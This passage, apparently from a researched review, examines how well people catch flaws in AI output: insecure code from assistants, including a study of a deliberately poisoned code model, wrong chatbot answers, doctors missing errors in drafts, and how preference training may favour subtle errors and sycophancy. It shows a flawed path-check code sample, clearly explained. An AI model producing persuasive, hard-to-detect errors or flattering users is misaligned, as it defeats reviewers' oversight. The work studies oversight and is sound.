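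Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether it was right became less willing to call a dot blue, while people who got no feedback became more willing. Their ability to tell blue dots from purple ones hardly changed in either case.

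A reviewer who got no feedback might therefore start objecting to trivial things as real flaws became rare. In searches, however, the usual effect often persists without feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff found. Caruso and colleagues found that it was considerably larger when people got feedback after every trial. Reviewers of AI output tend to get partial feedback. They soon learn that most of what they approved works, but they may never hear about a subtle flaw.

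People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so low expectation may not be the only cause. A reviewer would likewise both expect rare kinds of flaw less and have less practice at recognising them.

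The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, inserted among the ordinary trials, increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they made people more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one. Planting flaws in a reviewer's normal work might have a similar effect. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

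### The prediction for AI review

These results imply that as an AI system becomes more reliable, its reviewers should miss a larger share of the flaws that remain. This prediction was available before anyone had tested it on language models.

When flaws are rarer, people miss a larger share of them but may still let fewer through in total. At the rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured, searchers viewing 10,000 displays would miss 350 targets when half the displays contain one and 30 when 1% do. The number of targets caught falls much more steeply, from 4,650 to 70.

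The number of flawed plans that get through can rise if the system improves only a little and the reviewers relax a lot. Suppose 10 plans in 100 are flawed and reviewers catch 6 of them, so 4 get through. If a better planner produces 5 flawed plans in 100 but reviewers catch only one in ten of those, an average of 4.5 get through. The experiments don't show that detection would fall that far.

In the search experiments, the targets were just as easy to see when they were rare. A better AI system will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mostly subtle ones, and reviewers would then miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes even if they stayed as alert as before.

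## Programmers and insecure code from AI assistants, 2021 to 2026

The first AI coding assistants often made security mistakes, so rarity can't explain why programmers overlooked them. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, on 89 tasks chosen because they invited such mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to a summary in Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Because of how the tasks were chosen, the figure doesn't describe ordinary code, and no programmer had reviewed the programs.

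Programmers edit, reject and rewrite the suggestions they get from AI assistants, as Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a retrospective on one of the first experiments. A model can therefore generate plenty of insecure code without making finished programs any less secure.

Some experiments measure whether the finished program is insecure, while others measure whether the programmer kept an insecure suggestion, which counts as a flaw missed in review. The two measures can give very different results, because programmers also write vulnerabilities of their own and sometimes avoid one by accident.

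### Five tasks with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) examined finished programs. Of the 47 participants, two thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The study included six tasks, but one was too vague to score.

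| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partly secure, unusable or impossible to judge. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. The differences in insecure encryption and secure signatures were statistically significant, although the signature result compares one person out of 33 with three out of 14. For the database task, the paper's text gives the insecure share without the assistant as 7%, but its table gives 21%. The paper reports a significant difference on this task, but that result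 depends on the 7% figure, and at 21% chance could easily explain the difference.

Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for years of programming, student status and whether participants had taken a security class. Across all tasks, using the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 70% to no reduction. The assistant's effect was not statistically significant on any single task after correction for multiple tests. Never having taken a security class had about as large an effect as using the assistant. The assistant probably did make the code less secure, but the comparison group of 14 people was too small to show by how much.

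### A check that looks right

The folder task shows why such flaws are easy to accept. Participants had to write a function that opens a file, but only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens files, added the restriction to the request, and used the answer. In Python, an answer of this kind comes down to four lines:

```python
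def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The first line defines a function that takes a path, the address of a file. The second checks whether the path begins with "/safedir". If it doesn't, the third line ends the function without opening anything. Otherwise, the last line opens the file.

This check is worded almost like the task, and it passes the obvious tests, since the address "/safedir/notes.txt" opens and "/private/salaries.txt" doesn't. But in a path, two dots mean "go up one folder". The address "/safedir/../private/salaries.txt" passes the check because it begins with "/safedir", but the two dots lead back out of that folder, and the computer opens the salaries file. A symbolic link, an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else, also gets past the check.

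A safe version works out where the address leads before checking it. The flaw in the four lines is a missing step, not a false statement, so careful reading won't reveal it to someone who doesn't know the step is needed. Participants who got this task right tended to know about the step already or to come across it while searching the web. Half of the participants without the assistant also got the task wrong.

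### Confidence and distrust

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 is based on only two people.

People who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5, against 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code. On the signing task it was 1.0 against 3.5, though the 1.0 comes from one person and the 1.5 from about four. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so someone who had caught the assistant in a mistake would likely report less trust. Security knowledge could also explain both the distrust and the safer code. People with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's encryption code, against 22% for the others, and 7% of its database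 code, against 25%. On the signing task, experience made little difference to copying, and almost nobody wrote a secure answer.

Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits to the assistant's output. Suspicion may prompt programmers to look for an edit, but they still have to know which one to make, so telling them to be suspicious is not enough to make their code safe.

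### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and often make mistakes. The program stored its items in a linked list, where each entry records the location of the next. Half the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The researchers gave the students basic tests and two weeks to write 11 functions. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together, without knowing who had written it.

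The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether assisted students' rate of severe security bugs per line of code was at most 10% higher than unassisted students' rate. The assisted students averaged fewer severe bugs per line. The evidence that their rate was within the 10% limit was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed significance for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

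Students with the assistant had about as many severe bugs per compiling function as students without it, but more in total because they produced more code. Each compiling function contained 2.2 severe bugs on average with the assistant and 2.1 without. Assisted students got 204 functions to compile, compared with 139 for the others, and those functions contained about 55% more severe bugs in total (451 against 290).

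These results don't show that the students filtered out the model's mistakes. The researchers also had the model write the program on its own, audited five of the results, and found 2.0 severe bugs per compiling function. Students working alone, the model alone, and students using the model all did about equally badly. The logs are consistent with this, since about a third of the assisted students' code came from suggestions, as did 36% of their bugs.

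Sandoval and colleagues traced individual suggestions for one kind of bug. The program recorded where an item's name was stored instead of copying the name, so the list broke if something else cleared that storage. The final programs of 24 assisted students contained this bug, and in 17 cases it had first appeared in a suggestion. These students received 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53. The 77% they rejected is not a detection rate, because a suggestion appeared whenever a student paused for three quarters of a second, and typing on counted as rejecting it. One student received 69 of the 230. Four of the 24 wrote the bug themselves and never accepted a suggestion containing it.

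### Why the two results differ

The programming language is probably the biggest reason Perry's and Sandoval's results differ. On Perry's own C task, people with the assistant did slightly better than people without it, and nobody copied its output directly, partly because it kept answering in other programming languages. In his retrospective, Sandoval writes that programmers make so many mistakes in C, with or without help, that the bugs can hide a difference between the groups. He adds that the result could reverse for a web application, where the common mistakes involve databases and logins. Three of Perry's tasks were closer to that kind of work, and the assistant seemed to do harm on those.

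The working conditions differed too. Perry's participants asked for whole answers and had two hours for all their tasks, whereas Sandoval's students got short completions and had two weeks. The measures aren't comparable either, since Perry's team graded each answer and Sandoval's counted bugs per line.

Statistically, Perry's and Sandoval's results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Perry's confidence interval includes a very small effect, and Sandoval tested only one program in one language. Sandoval now describes the assistant as "basically security-neutral" in that task, but warns that code no worse than an unassisted group's is not necessarily safe, since both groups wrote many bugs.

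### Suggestions the researchers made insecure

Researchers can measure how often people accept bad suggestions only if they know which people received them. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to suggest insecure code for particular tasks, which is called poisoning. They recruited 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked in security, without telling them about the poisoning. Ten used the model to generate code from a description, ten used it to complete code they had begun, and ten had no AI tool. Their tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up the network address of a website.

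The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who had accepted that flaw from the tool.

| Flaw | Code generator | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
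| Operating system open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

In the database row, nine of the ten developers using the poisoned generator accepted its insecure line, a miss rate of 90%. The line built a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so a user could type a command of their own. Developers without the tool made the same mistake without any suggestion, so the finished code was just as bad in both groups. Comparing only the finished programs would not have revealed how often developers accepted the insecure line.

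Across the four flaws, developers with the generator had 40 chances to accept a flaw and did so 33 times. In three of the other seven cases, a developer altered the suggestion to make it safe. In another, the developer wrote the code without asking the tool. The last three cases came from one developer, who rejected two suggestions because they were unsure the code would work. That developer had no particular objection to the code's security and would presumably have rejected sound code as well. Oh and colleagues don't report how often developers rejected sound suggestions, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 33 acceptances.

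Some developers also wrote secure code without noticing the risk, so secure code does not prove that anyone detected a flaw. One developer without a tool wrote safe database code and later explained that they had made it safe by accident while fixing errors. Others avoided the operating-system flaw without thinking about it, because the dangerous option is off by default.

Most developers with the generator skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if the output was as expected. One security specialist tried to replace the fixed encryption key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the suggested code. The table records this as an acceptance, though the developer had evidently seen the problem. The specialists did no better than the others, and several said they had concentrated on getting the program to work. The participants earned only $12 and weren't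 working on their own products, so they had little reason to be thorough.

Warnings about insecure suggestions help some programmers but not all. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) had 76 freelancers write code for storing passwords. Most used an assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, the outdated algorithm that many reviewers in the 2022 inspection experiment also missed. Of the participants the researchers warned about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted weak code, believing it was secure.

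### Newer assistants, 2024 to 2026

Later experiments with ordinary assistants have produced results more favourable to the tools. In a 2024 study by Asare and colleagues, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure solutions to a harder problem when they had access to GitHub Copilot, but access made no difference on an easier one. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and reports a larger one. The researchers asked 159 freelancers to build a small web application with user accounts and to pay attention to security. The freelancers used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI.

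Among participants whose application worked, 40% of those without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those using Gemini. About 21% of the applications written without AI were open to injected database commands, compared with about 10% of those written with it. But 79% of applications written without AI and 76% of those written with it let attackers plant code that would run in other users' browsers. About 95% of both groups left out protection against forged requests, in which another website acts in the name of a logged-in user. About 84% of applications lacked adequate checks on what users typed, with hardly any difference between the groups.

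Participants averaged 1.8 out of five security points without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). Programming experience did improve scores. Gemini seems to have helped most with dangers programmers already had in mind. Nineteen participants mentioned guarding against injected database commands, but only four mentioned forged requests. Participants nevertheless rated the security of their own work above 5 on a seven-point scale, with or without AI.

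Jost and colleagues couldn't see the prompts or the suggestions, so they couldn't measure how often participants missed flaws in them. One participant reported catching a flaw in Gemini's first answers, which stored passwords as plain text, but nobody knows how many others received the same answer and kept it.

Asking programmers for security still improves their code when they use AI. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelancers to write the code that registers new users. They gave some an instruction to store passwords securely, some an instruction to use an AI tool, some both and some neither. The security instruction significantly improved the code, and telling people to use AI as well didn't weaken its effect. In an experiment with 20 students before such tools were common, none of those who weren't told to store passwords securely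 did so. In both periods, many programmers who could store passwords securely did so only when asked.

Programmers seldom ask the AI for secure code unless someone tells them to. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task of their choice. The tasks did not mention security. According to the paper's main account, none of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt, although a later passage implies that two did. These engineers had more reason than most to think of security because they had just been interviewed about it.

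Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that nobody had mentioned. One read the code for updating a user's profile and noticed that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering a different number. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and the AI pointed out a weakness to attacks that flood a server with traffic, which the engineer admitted not having thought of.

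Two of the 14 participants caught something, but this is not strictly a detection rate, because participants did different tasks and Bappy and colleagues don't report how many flaws each of them faced. With so few people, the share of similar engineers who would catch something could also be anywhere from 2% to 43%. One participant was satisfied with the result for the study but said they wouldn't be in a real job. Experience didn't separate those who caught something from those who didn't.

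### What current models produce

The Codex models that Perry and Sandoval tested, and the small model that Oh poisoned, are now outdated. Andročec tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026. Each model worked as an agent and built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Automated scanners then examined all 400 applications, and no human reviewed the code.

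The scanners reported 6,721 possible problems in the 400 complete applications, about 17 per application, most of them minor. They rated 699 as high severity, of which 542 concerned outside software packages with known vulnerabilities and 157 were of other kinds. These numbers aren't comparable to Pearce's 40%, because Andročec did not confirm that the findings were exploitable, and scanners can miss flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as letting one user edit another's profile. BaxBench, a benchmark that Andročec cites, had tested 11 earlier models on writing the server side of web applications, and about half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable.

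The paragraph of security requirements cut the scanners' findings by about a third with both models, and cut serious findings in the code the agents wrote themselves by nearly half. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on, often because the agents added logins to programs that had no users, and someone would have to check those packages too.

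## Wrong answers and advice from chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Programmers also ask chatbots questions and get back an explanation with a few lines of code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer and the documentation, and found errors in 52% of the answers. One wrong sentence was enough to count, so some of these answers may still have been useful. The mistakes were rarely obvious. Among the errors in code, 48% were faulty logic and only 2% faulty syntax, which a computer would have rejected at once.

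The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one without being told which was which. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them ran some. They still overlooked the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. The 39% is probably an average of individual rates, since no whole number of ratings would give the exact figure. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected ChatGPT's correct answers (the false-alarm rate).

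Participants judged about ten answers each in 20 minutes, and might have caught more mistakes with more time. But they also had a second answer to compare, which someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have, and four of them said this helped them spot mistakes.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If they had chosen at random, about 63% would have been wrong, so their preference did not indicate that an answer was correct. They identified which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so mistaking its answers for human ones does not explain their preference.

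### Hard questions and easy ones

People could supervise a chatbot quite well if they checked easy answers themselves and distrusted answers to hard questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. The researchers collected answers from 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023, the strongest of which was GPT-4. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. Each item had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how many people were expected to fail it.

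In a separate study, people recruited online marked models' answers to questions as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more answers, even though people can tell which questions are hard. According to Nature's news report on the study, *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* (2024), people mistook wrong answers for right ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and difficult questions.

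Zhou and colleagues found a safe range only for easy additions and a wider span of anagrams. In this range, both the model's errors and the reviewers' misses were rare. Anagrams are unusual because checking one is much easier than solving it. Anyone can confirm "acknowledgements" as the answer to "elmtweoascnednkg" by matching the letters, though few people could unscramble it themselves. A reviewer checking an answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, however, has to do most of the work of answering the question.

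The newer models also gave reviewers more wrong answers to catch, because they evaded fewer questions. Anyone can see that an evasion isn't an answer. Suppose an early model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, evades 30 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one gets 60 right, evades 2 and gets 38 wrong. The later model is more accurate, but reviewers have nearly twice as many wrong answers to catch.

Most participants were not experts, which matters for the graduate-level science questions. The study also excluded models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were anecdotes, and nobody tested whether reviewers noticed the errors. Models at the end of 2026 would get far more of the original questions right, which would leave fewer errors for reviewers to miss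 but wouldn't make them warier of answers to hard questions.

### Consultants and doctors

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half had to recommend which of its brands a company should invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers chose this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interviews led to a different one.

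About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with 70% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to use it. The training covered prompting and may have made them more willing to rely on the tool. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued on average, whether or not they were correct, so a client reading the report would have had trouble telling whether its recommendation was correct.

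These figures describe the consultants' final answers and are not detection rates, because consultants wrote their own prompts and the researchers did not give everyone the same wrong answer. Most people with GPT-4 still got the task right. On 18 other tasks that suited the model, consultants using it worked faster and produced better results, so relying on it was not unreasonable in general.

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary-care physicians to review the same 18 replies to patients, drafted by an AI model that the article does not name. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed signs of a blood clot, and one blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication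 of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe.

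Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is possible, but 22% of the drafts were flawed, a far higher share than in the experiments on rare targets, and 18 messages were too few for the physicians to get used to flawless drafts. The explanation is untested because the study had no second group with a different error rate. The study also had no group writing replies from scratch, so some of these physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft.

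Clinicians in hospitals seem more selective. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots they used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. But an edited message can still contain the original error, as the simulation showed. Fixing drafts properly also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on a study of 146,000 patient conversations, reported that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply.

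### Fluency, length and confidence

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had accepted wrong answers, seven of the 12 mentioned the logical, thorough and readable explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to how often they accepted wrong answers. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a strong relationship. A comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers is consistent with the writing style having an influence. ChatGPT's answers used about 21% more vocabulary associated with analytical thinking than the human answers, and 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". They did not use more words such as "always", so they sounded confident mostly because they hedged less. Human answers also warned of side effects more often.

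In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested such cues. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability, which serves as a measure of its internal confidence. An answer with a probability of 95% is more likely to be right than one with 40%, but the model may write an equally assured explanation for both. The researchers showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

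The study measured two gaps between people and the models. The calibration gap is the difference in how well their confidence matches accuracy overall. Someone who is 80% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time is badly calibrated. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is close to sensitivity in signal detection theory. People's confidence did worse on both measures than the models' own probabilities. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and they were more confident when explanations were longer, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

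The researchers then had the explanations express doubt in proportion to the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. So people do respond to honest hedging. But this can only help with mistakes the model is unsure about. If a model assigns 95% to a wrong answer, matching the wording to the probability makes the error more convincing. Separate research covers explanations as an aid to reviewers and whether training on human approval produces persuasive errors.

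People can follow bad advice even when it comes without polished language. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system, with no accompanying text. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. After that, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no clinical study that tested this.

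### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that people can check in their heads. The puzzles came from an expanded Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

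Participants could consult GPT-4o, built into the survey, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, people working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. With access to the AI, people got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 31% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people for whom the AI was set to be wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

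Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants opened the chat on about half the questions, and the table shows what they did with the advice. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity, calculated from the averages by counting any answer that differed from the advice as a rejection.

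| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

With 30 seconds per question, participants could hardly tell good advice from bad, though people who ran out of time may have distorted that result. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right, they rejected twice as much wrong advice and slightly less correct advice. They had therefore become better at distinguishing good advice from bad, whereas telling people to verify had not helped in Skitka's flight simulator.

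Even so, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Each may have worked by making people try harder at the puzzles, since participants in this condition also did much better on a question they had to answer alone (64% correct, against 42%). Outside a laboratory, reviewers rarely get such feedback. Money alone may do less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

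One objection to the word "surrender" is that people had good reason to trust GPT-4o, which could normally solve such puzzles and was unreliable only because of the hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The feedback condition partly answers the objection, because those participants could see the AI's errors as they went along and many kept following it. But they had only seven questions in which to learn that a familiar tool had become unreliable.

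The 80% in the first experiment also overstates how much harm the advice did. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all questions. If it affected only the 53% of questions on which people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. The other people who followed it would have been wrong anyway. This should not reassure reviewers, because an AI error that matches their own first guess is the hardest kind to notice.

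### What people say about checking

In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, with questions that were not limited to any one model. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about whether they checked the results, 75% said they did so at least sometimes, and 13% said always. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine.

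The survey and the experiments can both be right. People who check "sometimes" may skip the answer that is wrong, and those who do check it may still miss the error. Kabir's participants ran code and searched the web, and still missed 39% of the wrong answers. Survey respondents may also exaggerate how often they check. The question came straight after several others about how often AI makes mistakes, which makes it awkward to admit never checking. The pilots in the engine-fire simulations likewise described a stricter procedure than the one they had followed.

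About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who follow this rule will skip the check when errors are hard to see. If only three in ten wrong answers look odd, the rule can catch at most 30% of them, however thorough the check. The doctors who mistook a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug had a draft that looked ordinary.

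Other respondents had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool. Some thought checking wasted the time they had hoped to save. Respondents disliked being told yet again that AI makes mistakes and reacted better to advice to verify the results. Several wanted to know how to do that, and one asked for a quick and easy method because having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

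## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch, 2022 to 2026

Preference training may make a model's remaining errors harder to notice, because raters overlook subtle errors just as other reviewers do.

### How selection favours subtle errors

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 20% are subtly wrong. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the subtly wrong ones. After one round of training, the model produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in the approved set.

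| Kind of answer | Before training, out of 100 | Approved | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 | 70% |
| Obviously wrong | 30 | 3 | 5% |
| Subtly wrong | 20 | 14 | 25% |

Training has cut the model's wrong answers from 50% to 30% of the total, but it has mostly removed errors that a reviewer exactly as good as the raters would have caught anyway. Most of the remaining errors are subtle. In every 100 answers, this reviewer approved 17 of the 50 wrong ones before training (34%) and now approves about 18 of the 30 (59%).

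This can happen without the model intending to deceive people, as long as it sometimes makes subtle mistakes and raters approve those mistakes more often than they approve the average answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse preference training in the same way. In its idealised form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with the answer's reward:

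new probability = old probability × e<sup>β × reward</sup> ÷ Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z, the average weight, keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. In the example, the weight is the chance of approval, and Z is 0.57. A kind of answer becomes more common if its weight is above average, so the share of subtly wrong answers rises from 20% to 24.6% (20% × 0.70 ÷ 0.57).

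After that round, raters would approve 74% of all answers but only 70% of subtly wrong ones, so a second round would shrink the subtly wrong share slightly, to 23%. The miss rate would still climb, to 68%. With enough rounds, nearly all answers would be correct, because raters approve correct answers most often. But if raters approved subtly wrong answers more often than correct ones, say 85% of the time, subtly wrong answers would eventually replace the correct ones.

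Real training only approximates the formula. The reward model may predict people's approval incorrectly, and the trained model may produce kinds of answers it never gave before training.

### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people report. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or cautious tone, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

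Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious texts than in the models' normal ones, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more. The comparison uses overall error rates, so it can't show which errors people missed, or whether an assertive tone made them worse at spotting errors or only less willing to report them. The researchers whose judgments served as the ground truth had also designed the experiment.

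Assertive texts also got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate set of 900 outputs, a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Training on such ratings would penalise a mistake less than an evasion, which may partly explain why the newer models that Zhou and colleagues tested evaded so few questions.

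Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than models of similar rated quality from Cohere, where two of the researchers worked. But the models also differed in other ways.

Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency in five AI assistants. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

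Later work suggests this pressure exists but varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, the difference varied in size between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

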